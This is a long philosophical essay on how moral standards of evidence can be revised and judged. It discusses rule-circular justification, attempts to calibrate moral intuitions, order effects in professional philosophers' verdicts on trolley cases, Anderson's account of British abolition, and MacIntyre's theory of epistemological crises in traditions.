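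People may also lack a single consistent rule. Field suggests that someone follows a rule when her behaviour mostly fits it and she tends to approve of behaviour that fits and disapprove of behaviour that does not. This criterion is vague, so there may be no fact about which of two similar rules Anna was following before she read any psychology. Field also allows that a person can be committed to several policies that are inconsistent when taken together.

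Perhaps Anna trusted both her disgust and experiments, but had no policy for conflicts between them. When they conflicted, she sided with the experiments because trusting her disgust would also have meant condemning the nurse who changes soiled sheets. That was a reason to side with them, even if no rule she already had made it decisive. Nothing she had done before need be evidence of a hidden rule for breaking ties, though one could insist that she must have had one.

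### Rebuilding the ship

Neurath's sailors, who replace a beam while resting on the other timbers, are a better picture of someone like this. Suppose a person has three standards and replaces one only when the other two count against it. She could never replace all three at once, but after three replacements she might have none of the standards she started with, like the community whose standards went from {A, B} to {C, D}.

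Such a series can also end with standards that the original ones would have condemned. Suppose that someone who trusts method 1 uses it to estimate the accuracy of methods 1, 2 and 3, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 60, 70 and 50. She switches to method 2. Using method 2, she estimates their accuracy at 60, 70 and 80, so she switches to method 3. Both times she followed the recommendation, in Lewis's sense, of a method she trusted, but by her original estimates, her final method is the least accurate of the three. Worrall demanded a fixed core of principles because he feared changes of this kind.

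The procedure for revising standards did not change in either example. In the first, the person always replaced a standard when two others counted against it. If she later decides that one strong objection is enough, she changes the procedure, and we can ask what procedure she used to make that change. If she used the old one, the numbered argument applies to it, and she could not have used it to reach a rival that gives a different result in that same case. So Neurath's picture does not refute the argument. It suggests that what stays fixed may be a procedure for revising standards, which people using it would not count as one of the standards.

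A Neurathian can reply that sailors don't repair everything by one procedure, and that we should not assume a single rule behind all their repairs. This seems plausible as a description of people, but less plausible for a computer program, because someone has to write its procedure down.

*The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* defends a similar view of science, in which inductive inferences support each other without forming a hierarchy. On this account, the threat of an infinite regress comes from assuming a hierarchy. Without one, some support has to be circular, but the book argues that this circularity is benign. It also addresses the worry that the same evidence might support many such systems.

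### Using a rule in its own defence

The smallest circle of justification is a single rule that supports itself. For example, we might argue that induction will keep working because it has worked in the past. Philosophers call this argument *rule-circular* because it uses the rule it defends without stating it as a premise.

Counter-induction is the rule of expecting the future to differ from the past. Someone who follows it expects the sun not to rise tomorrow because it has risen every morning so far. His predictions have nearly always failed, but by his rule that is a reason to expect the next ones to succeed. Counter-induction therefore passes its own test as easily as induction does, so passing that test cannot justify induction.

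Michael Dummett, Michael Friedman and Paul Boghossian have all defended rule-circular justifications of logic. As *Knowledge of Validity* explains, they want to show how people who already reason by *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer q from p and "if p then q", can be justified in believing that the rule is valid. They are not trying to persuade a sceptic who refuses to use the rule. Their aim is therefore more modest, but a counter-inductivist could defend his own rule in the same way. Defenders of rule-circularity therefore need to say who is entitled to start reasoning with which rules.

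Boghossian proposes that we may start with rules we must follow in order to have certain concepts. On this view, nobody could have the concept *if* without being prepared to reason by modus ponens, so we may use that rule before we have any argument for it. No concept requires us to follow counter-induction, but none seems to require induction either, since someone could understand "raven" and "black" and still refuse to predict the colour of the next raven. Timothy Williamson has also objected that the logician Vann McGee published counterexamples to modus ponens and yet obviously understands the word "if".

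David Enoch and Joshua Schechter propose that we may rely on a basic method if it is indispensable to a project that rationality requires us to pursue, such as explaining what we observe or deciding what to do. A method is indispensable in this sense if we cannot succeed without it and can succeed with it, provided success is possible at all. This favours methods like induction, since nobody needs counter-induction to explain anything. The obvious objection is that we might need an unreliable method. A lost hiker with only one map has good reason to use it even if it is inaccurate.

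The two proposals permit rather little in ethics. Understanding the word "wrong" does not seem to require trusting disgust or scripture. We may be unable to decide how to live without giving some weight to how things strike us morally. If so, Enoch and Schechter's proposal supports starting from those impressions. That would entitle Anna and Kass to begin with their own moral judgments, including the ones they disagree about.

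### A teacher who says to think for yourself

Suppose Ruth's fundamental standard in ethics is to believe what her teacher says. (A scripture would work the same way.) He teaches that lying is always wrong, and that his students should follow their own careful judgment wherever it conflicts with his teaching. A man with an axe comes to the door and asks where Ruth's flatmate is, and Ruth judges that she should lie.

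Her situation fits the numbered argument. R is her rule of believing the teacher, R\* is the rule of following her own judgment, and p is the claim that lying to this man is wrong. R requires her to believe p, because the teacher says that lying is always wrong. R also requires her to follow R\*, by which she should reject p.

If Titelbaum is right, Ruth cannot solve her problem by continuing to believe her teacher but lying anyway. He discusses a similar case from Brian Weatherson, in which brilliant Kantian professors have given Frances strong reasons to believe that lying to the axeman is wrong. Weatherson thinks she should lie while believing that she should not. Titelbaum answers that whatever makes the professors worth believing about lying also makes them worth obeying.

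The case is easier if Ruth's trust in the teacher was derived from her own judgment, formed over the years, that he was wise. That judgment was then the more basic standard all along, and his advice only reminds her of it.

If her trust really was fundamental, she could consistently adopt an exemption like Elga's and believe the teacher about everything except whom to believe. But then, out of loyalty to him, she would be ignoring his advice to think for herself. She could just as consistently adopt the opposite exemption and let his advice about judgment override his particular teachings. The argument shows that she needs some exemption but doesn't help her choose one.

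Suppose she chooses the second, lies to the axeman, and relies on her own judgment from then on. We can find out whether her fundamental standard has changed by asking what she would do if the teacher withdrew his advice. If she would go back to believing whatever he says, she has been relying on him the whole time. After ten years of judging for herself, though, she might first consider whether he was right to withdraw it. Her own judgment would then have become fundamental, perhaps gradually. She began to trust it because the teacher told her to, but she might now say she trusts it because it has served her well. That reason is rule-circular, because she has to use her own judgment to decide whether it has served her well.

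## Can anything in ethics show that a standard of evidence is a bad one?

A doctor who trusts an unreliable blood test has an advantage over Ruth. The doctor can notice that her standard of evidence is failing, because some patients who test negative will fall ill, whatever she thinks of the test. In ethics, it seems that only a moral judgment can count against another moral judgment. If so, someone with a bad standard may never get a result that looks bad to her.

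Robert Cummins thinks this difference is fatal to reflective equilibrium. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (1998), he grants that the method has the same form as ordinary science. In both, people construct a theory to fit their data, dismiss some awkward data as noise, and amend the theory to fit the rest. A scientific theory then has to predict something new, and if the prediction succeeds, the theory has probably captured a real pattern. But a successful prediction supports a theory only if we can trust the observations, and Cummins thinks we have no comparable grounds for trusting moral intuitions, meaning immediate judgments like Anna's verdict on the footbridge.

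### Calibrating intuitions

When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins says the proper response was to point the telescope at objects whose size, shape and distance people already knew.

Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, explains why Cummins thinks nobody can usefully calibrate intuitions. Calibrating them would require correct answers from some other source. Experts' intuitions can't supply those answers because nobody has calibrated them either, and testing people on cases where everyone already agrees would be pointless. The remaining source is a theory that can tell us which acts are wrong without relying on intuitions, and anyone who had such a theory would not need intuitions. Cummins concludes that philosophical intuition is "epistemologically useless, since it can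 be calibrated only when it is not needed".

Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail the same test. An eye doctor checks her patients' vision with a chart, but she has to use her own eyes, and if a colleague has checked hers, someone had to check his. Cummins was also less demanding about the telescope. People knew the size of a tower by looking at and measuring it, which depends on eyesight, and nobody could compare the telescope's image of the moon with a closer view.

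Irikefe seems right that Cummins asks too much. But the senses are still easier to check than intuitions, because we have several senses. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, so touch can expose an error of sight. The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that intuitions divide into kinds that can check each other like this. Suppose two sources each condemn 80% of wrong acts and 20% of permissible ones. If their errors are independent, condemnation by both multiplies the odds that an act is wrong by 4 × 4 = 16. If one source merely copies the other, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 4. Anna's disgust and her sense of fairness may both come from her upbringing, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

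Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues have proposed a less demanding kind of calibration, in which we check a source on part of its subject, then use a theory of how the source works to argue that it will do as well on the rest. They doubt philosophers have a suitable theory. Irikefe thinks they do, because people judge imaginary cases with the same abilities they use every day to tell that someone is being cruel. He would extend our trust in everyday judgments to imaginary cases that could easily happen, unless experiments show that a particular case misleads people.

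Irikefe also cites a study that shows what partial calibration in ethics might look like, although he uses it for another purpose. Guy Kahane and colleagues found in 2015 that people who would sacrifice one person to save several, as in the footbridge case, were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expenses by about $3,000. If we take it as known that padding expenses is wrong, those who approve of pushing seem to do somewhat worse on an easy case. The correlation was only 0.25, so each answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Someone can also be wrong about expenses and right about footbridges. The test itself relies on a moral judgment to decide which answers are correct. But both sides of the footbridge dispute could accept that judgment before seeing the results, so it is a fairer standard than either side's view of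 the footbridge.

### Learning about value from the world

Moral realists think there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes about them. Some of them have a more ambitious reply to Cummins. Richard Boyd argued in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) that scientific methods depend on theories as much as moral methods do. A physicist uses theories about her instruments to decide which readings to trust. If those theories are roughly true, her methods will lead to better theories, which will improve her methods. Boyd thought moral inquiry could improve in the same way. He identified goodness with whatever satisfies important human needs, along with the social arrangements that help people satisfy them together. We can learn about both from experience.

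In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton described how such learning might work. A dehydrated traveller feels ill and wants a glass of milk, which will make him feel worse. If he happens to drink clear fluids instead and recovers, he may come to want them in future, even if he never learns why they work. Railton suggested that societies can learn similarly. When a society's norms neglect a group's interests, the group's discontent creates pressure to change the norms, although a weak group may fail to change them.

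Both accounts need a reasonably good starting point. Boyd's physicist improves only if her first theories are roughly true, and with bad enough theories she might choose worse and worse instruments. In physics, we have evidence of a good start, because predictions come true and machines work. Discontent is observable too, but we need a moral view to treat it as a sign of injustice. A plantation owner could see the same discontent as a sign that he had been too lenient.

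Welch (2014), in *Moral Strata*, thinks people exaggerate the difference between science and ethics because they compare different levels of the two, such as the discovery of DNA's structure and a debate about the highest good. He adapts Laudan's division of science into facts, methods and aims to moral discourse, where people apply words like "cruel" and "honest" to particular acts, make claims about means, such as "justice requires an independent judiciary", and state ends, such as the greatest happiness. Careful observation can support or undermine the claims about means.

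This answers part of the objection, but the comparison with Laudan is not exact, because his methods are ways of finding things out and Welch's means are ways of achieving moral ends. A moral counterpart to blinding would be a rule like "to find out whether an institution is fair, ask the people it treats worst". Evidence about the effects of independent judges doesn't show whether we should follow that rule.

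Another of Welch's examples does show how a prediction could count against a standard of moral evidence. He imagines a people who practise human sacrifice because they believe the world would otherwise end. They could stop and see what happens. If the world survives, they have refuted a causal claim rather than a moral one. But if they learned that claim from priests whom they also trust about right and wrong, they now have reason to trust the priests less about right and wrong too. People can check any authority who makes both factual and moral claims in the same way, by testing the factual ones. The priests may reply that they understand duties better than they understand what keeps the world from ending. The check also doesn't work on someone who relies only on his own moral feelings, since those feelings give him no predictions to test.

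### If moral truth depends on us

Many philosophers reject the realist's picture. Constructivists hold that moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure, such as the principles people would agree to under fair conditions. A standard of evidence is then bad if it leads people to mistaken beliefs about those results. Someone who consults only members of her own class will probably be wrong about what everyone would accept, and she can discover this by talking to other people. It is harder to see how she could discover a mistake about which conditions are fair, because the procedure cannot begin until someone has answered that question.

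Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not describe facts. To them, calling a standard of evidence bad means disapproving of forming attitudes by that standard. A judge who discovers that she is harsher before lunch may disapprove of letting hunger influence her and start to discount the judgments she makes when hungry. She has revised her standard for a reason, but whether the new standard is better is a further question about attitudes. This account is close to Field's view of standards of evidence in general.

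On all these views, people can have bad standards. The views differ on what those people would be wrong about, so it is useful to look for checks that work whichever view is right.

### Order effects among philosophers

One way to check a source of evidence is to see whether it gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's.

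The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers accepted. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports the results for the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect. The doctrine could explain why it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge but permissible to divert the trolley. Of the philosophers who read about diverting first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read about pushing first. When the researchers used two pairs of cases, 70% endorsed it if the order favoured such distinctions and 28% if the order disfavoured them. Specialists in ethics did little better, at 62% and 29%.

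Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read about two ways to save five people from a runaway boxcar, each of which would kill one person. One was to divert the boxcar. The other, in half the questionnaires, was to push someone into its path, and in the rest it was to pull a lever that dropped someone there through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The last column below gives the size of the order effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers.

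| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Dropping | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Diverting | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

These figures combine both groups, because the researchers found no reliable difference between philosophers and others in the size of the effect. They asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest (a median of 98 seconds for the first case, compared with 49), but the order affected them just as much.

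Participants gave pushing and diverting the same rating 24% of the time if they read about diverting first, and 45% of the time if they read about pushing first. Since the order was random, at least 21 in every 100 people would presumably have given a different answer in the other order. Either the two acts are equally bad or they aren't, so each of those people would be wrong in one of the two orders. We can conclude this without knowing which answer is right, if we assume that the order in which someone reads two stories doesn't affect whether the acts in them are wrong.

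When Cummins asked for independent access to the truth, he overlooked that we can show a source is unreliable without such access, by finding that the source contradicts itself. We may still need it to show that a source is reliable. Passing the consistency test is much less informative than failing it, because a source that always gives the same answer could be wrong every time.

The experiment also tests the filters that Rawls and others put on considered judgments. Many philosophers think that reflection and training make a judgment better evidence. Here neither made people less sensitive to order, and philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were as sensitive to it as those who did not. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally in one order and 56% in the other. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but there were only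 99 specialists and the difference was not statistically significant. However, thinking about a questionnaire for a minute or two is much less than working on a problem for years, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that they still would not expect the leading authorities on these cases to be swayed so easily.

There is weaker evidence that order affects which principles philosophers endorse. In 2015, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect when they read about diverting first, and 62% when they read about it second. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the original study, too few for a proper comparison. The earlier result needs more support before anyone relies on it.

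Schwitzgebel and Cushman also studied the effect of wording. In one case, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In cases like this, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options described how many would die, but only 32% did when they described how many would be saved. Some researchers have suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the difference reasonable. But this doesn't explain why the wording influenced participants less in the second such case they read than in the first.

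Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five effects of this kind on laypeople and specialists in moral philosophy. Overall, the effects were somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the five, only the choice between describing outcomes as deaths or as lives saved clearly influenced the philosophers. In a case about a shark, asking about saving five swimmers or about killing one fisherman made a difference only to the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers cannot tell without experiments which of their judgments are better than other people's. Horvath adds that these biases are a problem even if intuitions only reveal our own commitments, because the biases can prevent us from finding out what those commitments are.

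### Where a judgment comes from

Singer and Greene think we should give little weight to our reaction against pushing the man off the footbridge. The order effects are awkward for them, because the order of the cases changed the judgment about pushing much less than the judgment about diverting. But their argument is about what causes the judgment about pushing, and a steady judgment may still have a bad cause.

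Singer raised this kind of doubt long before researchers scanned people's brains as they considered trolley problems. In a 1974 passage that Welch quotes, Singer suggested that our particular moral judgments might all be leftovers of abandoned religions, of "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or of customs that groups once needed to survive. He thought it might be best to ignore these judgments and start from moral axioms that are as close to self-evident as possible. But something also causes an axiom to seem self-evident, and a thorough debunker should investigate that cause too.

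Greene's version focuses on harm that is "up close and personal". An article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the claim that our sensitivity to such harm reflects a "contingent, nonmoral feature of our evolutionary history". Selim Berker, in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), reconstructed the best version of the argument along these lines:

1. The judgment that pushing is wrong responds to how close and personal the harm is.
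2. How close and personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So the judgment responds to something that makes no moral difference, and we should not give it any weight.

Berker replied that the argument depends mainly on its second premise, and that this premise comes from moral reflection, not brain scans. Once we accept it, we need to know only which features of a case people respond to, not which parts of the brain they use.

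He is right about the second premise, but the first still depends on psychology, and people are often wrong about what influences them. In the boxcar experiment, pushing and dropping both use a person's body to stop the boxcar, and the main difference between them is physical contact. Participants gave pushing an average rating of 5.3, dropping 4.5 and diverting 3.7, so removing the contact closes about half the gap between pushing and diverting. Few people would defend the view that killing someone by hand is worse than killing him with a lever, so there is a good case for discounting that half. The other half is what we would expect if people object to using someone as a tool, and Anna thinks that this does make a moral difference. To debunk that part of the judgment, Greene would need a premise that she rejects.

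Debunking arguments therefore need moral premises, but they can still persuade someone who is surer of the premise than of the judgment they challenge. Almost everyone agrees that the order of two stories is morally irrelevant, and nearly as many would say the same about physical contact. The claim that using someone as a means is morally irrelevant is much more controversial, so an argument with that premise will mostly convince people who already doubted the judgment.

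*Against Reflective Equilibrium?* reconstructs and extends a later argument of Greene's that does not single out any feature as irrelevant. The argument is that our intuitive judgments come from fast mental processes that trade some accuracy for speed. These processes work well enough in ordinary circumstances, but we shouldn't trust them on problems with which we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". Similarly, our quick expectations about how objects move serve us well in daily life but are unreliable in physics.

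This version avoids Berker's objection but has other problems. Railton has argued that intuitive responses can adapt, so they need not fail in new circumstances. It is also difficult to tell which moral problems are unfamiliar in the relevant sense, since people have long been sacrificing some for the sake of others. In physics, we found out where our quick expectations fail by measuring how things move. Ethics has nothing like those measurements, so the argument gives us a general reason for caution but doesn't show which judgments are wrong. In its extended form, the argument applies to debatable principles as well as to verdicts about cases, so someone who finds it self-evident that we should maximise happiness has as much to worry about as someone who finds it obvious that we should not push the man.

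### Living by a norm

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that we should treat moral principles as hypotheses and test them by acting on them. Suppose a father believes that children should obey without question. He expects to raise respectful and contented children. If they become frightened and deceitful, he may discover that he does not want obedience on those terms. His principle led him to expect that he would be glad of the results, so his disappointment would be about as close as ethics comes to a failed prediction.

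The experience can also discredit a standard of evidence. If the father adopted the rule because his own father strongly recommended it, he now has a reason to give his father's moral advice less weight. But this check on the standard depends on how he reacts. A harsher man might be pleased that his children were frightened, and a proud one might blame their friends. The check also depends on whose reactions count, because the children might have told him much earlier that the rule was bad.

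Elizabeth Anderson addressed this problem in a 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, which examines Britain's abolition of slavery. She argues that power over other people biases our views about what we owe them, and that argument among the powerful does little to correct the bias. In her view, we have better grounds for calling a moral change progress if it came about through practices that counteract such biases, including active resistance by the people the old norm harmed.

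In the British case, people discounted the testimony of slaves above all. Colonial courts in the West Indies generally refused to hear a slave's evidence against a white person. Readers in Britain could also be hard to convince. When Mary Prince published an account of her enslavement in 1831, her editor, Thomas Pringle, printed supporting statements from other people, and a later edition included a description of the scars on her back.

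Several things made this testimony harder to dismiss. Olaudah Equiano, who described his enslavement in a bestselling 1789 autobiography, was an obvious counterexample to claims that Africans could not reason or give a reliable account of their lives. Abolitionists collected evidence from sailors and ships' surgeons that supported what former slaves said. Planters had assured the British public that their slaves were contented, but large revolts in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831–32 made that very hard to believe. In the 1820s, the British government pressed its colonies to let slaves testify, at first only if a clergyman certified that the witness understood the meaning of an oath.

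People who came to accept slaves' testimony probably revised a derived standard of evidence by relying on a more basic one, that we should believe informed and honest witnesses. The clergyman's certificate suggests that only the application of a standard changed, since the courts already required witnesses to understand an oath and the reform let slaves show that they did. But the refusal to hear slaves was also a rule about evidence, and for someone who gave it up, a slave's report began to count as evidence. Anna may likewise have revised her trust in disgust by relying on a more basic standard.

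A more fundamental change would have been to treat slaves as authorities on what others owed them, and not only on what others had done to them. A reader could believe all of Mary Prince's account of floggings and still leave the moral conclusions to Parliament. There is little sign that Parliament made this change. When it abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it granted slave-owners £20 million in compensation and gave the slaves nothing. It also required most of them to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", without pay for much of the week, until 1838.

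The results of emancipation show why this matters for Dewey's test. Many people in Britain saw emancipation as an experiment and judged it by sugar output. In Jamaica output fell, partly because many former slaves left the plantations to farm their own land. Someone judging by sugar could call the experiment a failure, while those former slaves had good reason to call it a success, even though both could observe the same harvests. To settle the disagreement, we have to decide whose experience of the new arrangement counts as evidence, which is the question the experiment might have helped to answer. It seems reasonable to give most weight to people who have lived under both arrangements, as we would in comparing two jobs or two medical treatments, and in this case those people were the former slaves.

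A change in a moral principle is easily mistaken for a change in a standard of moral evidence. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) summarise the philosopher Manuel Cordes's example of a change in principle. English law long barred the state from prosecuting someone again for a crime of which a court had acquitted him. DNA testing then made it possible to show, sometimes years later, that an acquitted person had been at the scene of a murder. Some acquitted people also confessed, such as William Dunlop, who repeatedly admitted to a killing of which a court had acquitted him in 1991. Many people thought it unjust for the rule to protect such defendants, and in 2003 Parliament created an exception for serious crimes where there is new and compelling evidence.

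In this case, new facts led people to revise a principle, and DNA testing changed the standards of evidence about who committed a crime. But the standard of *moral* evidence stayed the same. People still treated their judgment that a particular result was unjust as a reason to amend the principle, and the new tests only gave them more cases to judge. The standard would have changed if they had decided, for example, that anger at an acquittal is too unreliable to count against a principle.

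## What makes a change of standards an improvement?

People who came to believe the testimony of former slaves thought they had become better judges of slavery, and hardly anyone now would disagree. But people who change a standard of evidence usually approve of the change, because they now judge it by the new standard.

Suppose Tom joins a commune whose leader teaches that doubts about him come from selfishness. Tom used to treat a doubt about an order as a reason to question it. After six months of lectures, little sleep and no visitors, he treats each doubt as a sign that he needs more instruction. He believes he can now tell right from wrong better. His sister, who left the commune a year earlier, believes that leaving improved her own moral judgment. They can hardly both be right, so approving of a change afterwards does not show that it was an improvement. Tom's approval is even weaker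 evidence than his sister's, because his new standard lets him dismiss any doubt that might have changed his mind.

One way to judge a change of standards is by how it came about. According to *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, the justification a conversion can have depends partly on its mechanism. Tom's lack of sleep is an easy case, since nobody thinks exhausted people reason better. But four years at a university also change what people count as evidence, and some critics call that indoctrination too. To answer them, we need a standard for telling which mechanisms are good.

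### MacIntyre on epistemological crises

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre proposed looking instead at the problem that a change of standards is supposed to solve. *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science* (MacIntyre 1977) starts from everyday shocks. For example, a man believes his employers value him highly until they suddenly fire him. He had taken their behaviour as clear evidence of esteem, and now sees that it fitted other interpretations just as well. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. To get over it, the man has to correct his belief about his employers and also understand how he could reasonably have believed what he did and been so wrong. Otherwise he will have little reason to trust his impressions of the next employer.

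Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, describes MacIntyre's contrast between Jane Austen's Emma and Hamlet. Emma discovers her mistake and moves straight to a new certainty, while Hamlet realises that he could be wrong again. MacIntyre thinks philosophers have usually been like Emma. In his view, the most we can claim for any belief is that it belongs to "the best account anyone has been able to give so far", and he expects our idea of what makes an account the best to change as well.

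In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre applied this to traditions of inquiry. For him, a tradition is an argument that a community carries on over generations, with its own questions and standards for answering them. Its members begin by accepting certain texts or authorities, later notice conflicts and gaps, and then revise their beliefs to resolve these problems. They come to accept standards of reasoning because these helped to overcome the faults of earlier ones. MacIntyre thinks nobody can reason from outside every tradition, but a tradition can still fail by its own standards when its members find that they no longer make progress on their own problems with the methods they trust.

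As Lutz explains, a new view resolves such a crisis if it meets three conditions:

1. It solves the problems that caused the crisis.
2. It explains why the tradition had been open to that kind of failure.
3. It fits into the continuing history of the tradition. Flett, in *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Enquiry in Polanyian Perspective*, takes this to mean continuity with the tradition's defining beliefs.

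The first condition is MacIntyre's best answer to the worry about approval afterwards, because people recognised the problem by the old standards before anyone adopted the new ones. Tom faced no such problem when he joined the commune.

Sometimes the solution comes from a rival tradition. People whose tradition is in crisis may learn the rival's ways of thinking as a "second first language" and find that its members can explain the crisis better than their own tradition can. MacIntyre thinks they should then admit defeat. Flett notes that switching to the rival fails to meet the third condition, because the old tradition does not continue. Even so, *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) presents this conversion as a move towards greater intelligibility, not an irrational choice. Continuity therefore seems less important than the other two conditions.

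### A crisis in physics

Yoston (2019) reports in *Staying Grounded* that one of MacIntyre's examples is Niels Bohr's resolution of paradoxes that Ludwig Boltzmann had derived in classical mechanics. The paradoxes concerned heat, and nitrogen gas illustrates the problem.

In classical theory, the heat in a gas divides equally among all the ways its molecules can move. A nitrogen molecule can travel in three directions, rotate about two axes and vibrate like a spring, and the vibration counts twice. That makes seven shares, so warming a standard amount of the gas by one degree should take 7/2 × R of heat, where R is a constant. At room temperature it takes about 5/2 × R, as if the molecules did not vibrate. Physicists accepted both the theory and the measurements, so this was a failure by their own standards.

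In quantum theory, a vibration of frequency ν can take up energy only in steps of size hν, and its average energy at temperature T is

hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1),

where h and k are constants. For nitrogen at room temperature, one step is about eleven times kT, which is roughly the energy available, so the vibration takes up almost nothing. That solves the problem. It also shows why classical physicists could not solve it, since they assumed that a molecule can take up energy in any amount. When kT is much larger than hν, the formula gives very nearly kT, which is the classical answer, so physicists could keep the old results wherever they had worked.

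Physicists changed a standard of evidence as well. They used to consider a theory incomplete if it did not determine when each event happens. Quantum theory gives only the probability that an atom will emit light in the next second, and most physicists stopped seeing this as a fault. They could explain why the old expectation had seemed reasonable. Chance variations among n atoms usually amount to about 1/√n of the total, so for 10²⁰ atoms, roughly the number in a few grains of sand, they come to one part in ten billion, which is too small to notice.

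This change of standard meets MacIntyre's conditions less clearly than the change of theory does, because the problem about heat did not force anyone to give up the old expectation that earlier conditions determine every event. Einstein never gave it up, and in 1952 David Bohm published a version of quantum theory that satisfies it.

### A crisis in ethics

Another of MacIntyre's examples is Thomas Aquinas. In the thirteenth century, Christian teachers trained on Augustine began to read Aristotle's *Ethics* in full. Augustine had held that people's apparent virtues are not true virtues unless they direct them towards God. Aristotle was a pagan who argued about courage and justice from ordinary human experience, and many readers found his arguments too good to dismiss. But if Augustine was right, it was unclear why a pagan's experience should count as evidence about virtue.

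Aquinas answered that people can acquire, by practice, real but incomplete virtues that serve the good they can reach in this life, and that complete virtue also requires God's grace. This let him use Aristotle's arguments as evidence about part of ethics. He could also explain the conflict, because Augustine had judged virtues by a final goal that Aristotle did not know about. He kept Augustine's belief that nobody is fully virtuous without the love of God. On this somewhat simplified account, he met all three conditions.

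Later events are awkward for MacIntyre. In 1277 the authorities at Paris and Oxford condemned a number of Aristotelian teachings, including some of Aquinas's, and the following generations took their questions from Aquinas's critic John Duns Scotus and from William of Ockham. Lutz describes this as a case in which leading thinkers harmed their tradition through changes they thought were improvements, but he adds that this is how it looks to a follower of Aquinas. A follower of Scotus, who held that the will determines itself, might say that Aquinas had left the will too little freedom, that Scotus had solved this problem, and that admiration for Aristotle explained the mistake.

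### The charge of relativism

If each side can tell the story in its own favor, the result of MacIntyre's test may depend on who applies it. Jennifer Herdt made a related criticism in 1998, which Lott (2002) examines in detail in *Reasonably Traditional*. Herdt found a general principle behind MacIntyre's account. Roughly, if members of tradition B can explain a crisis in tradition A convincingly by A's own standards, and B faces no similar crisis, rationality requires members of A to admit that B is superior.

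Herdt argued that this principle puts MacIntyre in a dilemma. If it applies to everyone, he has supplied the kind of tradition-independent standard that he said nobody could find. If it applies only within his own tradition, other people can ignore it, and he has not escaped relativism. She suggested that he might avoid this by showing that every tradition of inquiry presupposes the principle.

Lott replies that Herdt confuses the justification of a claim with its truth. A doctor may have learned from her teachers in Glasgow that dirty water spreads cholera, but the claim is also true in Lima. MacIntyre can likewise use the resources of one tradition to defend his principle and claim that it holds for all of them. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel 2015) also rejects the charge that MacIntyre must either contradict himself or accept relativism.

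Lott's distinction seems to clear MacIntyre of contradicting himself, but it is less help to someone who wants a reason to accept the principle. Tom's leader could teach that unsolved problems are tests of loyalty, and then no crisis would ever count against the commune. MacIntyre could reply that people who never count anything as a failure are not inquiring. That seems right, but Tom may not care whether he is inquiring. Flett similarly complains that MacIntyre does not explain why anyone should commit to a tradition in the first place.

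Yoston raises a different problem. A bad standard might cause a series of crises, each of which inventive people resolve without noticing that the standard caused it. Judicial torture in continental Europe is a plausible example. Courts knew that people in pain confess to things they have not done, so they required defendants to repeat their confessions later, away from the torture chamber, and looked for details that only the culprit would know. Each safeguard addressed a recognised problem, came with an explanation of earlier mistakes, and kept continuity with existing practice. But a defendant who retracted his confession could be tortured again, so the courts went on relying on a very unreliable source of evidence for centuries.

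MacIntyre's conditions also help only if people notice that something has gone wrong. Lutz reports MacIntyre's view that early modern universities mostly enforced conformity and became intellectually sterile as a result. A community can avoid crises for a long time by silencing the people who would point out what has gone wrong, as Tom's leader does by forbidding visitors.

### Starting from monstrous judgments

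Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath describe someone who has no crisis to resolve and who believes, calmly and after due consideration, that morality requires killing at random. If his other judgments and his principles agree with this belief, he is in reflective equilibrium. In the formal model of Beisbart, Betz and Brun, he would get a perfect score of 1, however its criteria are weighted, if he started with one principle and everything it implies and never changed his mind.

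Kelly and McGrath would exclude such a judgment from the process. Their opponents answer that excluding it would require moral criteria, which reflection might overturn. Another reply, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who could follow every procedure and still reach absurd conclusions without discrediting science. This comparison helps less than it seems to, because other scientists can show the creationist that his predictions failed.

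Another reply, from Yuri Cath, is that a perverse equilibrium may not be unreasonable for someone who starts so far from the rest of us. T. M. Scanlon says instead that a person can search for equilibrium conscientiously without being justified in accepting what he finds. When two people reach different equilibria, Scanlon would find the points where they diverged and ask who made the better decision at each. That seems right, but the killer can examine the same points and decide every one in his favour.

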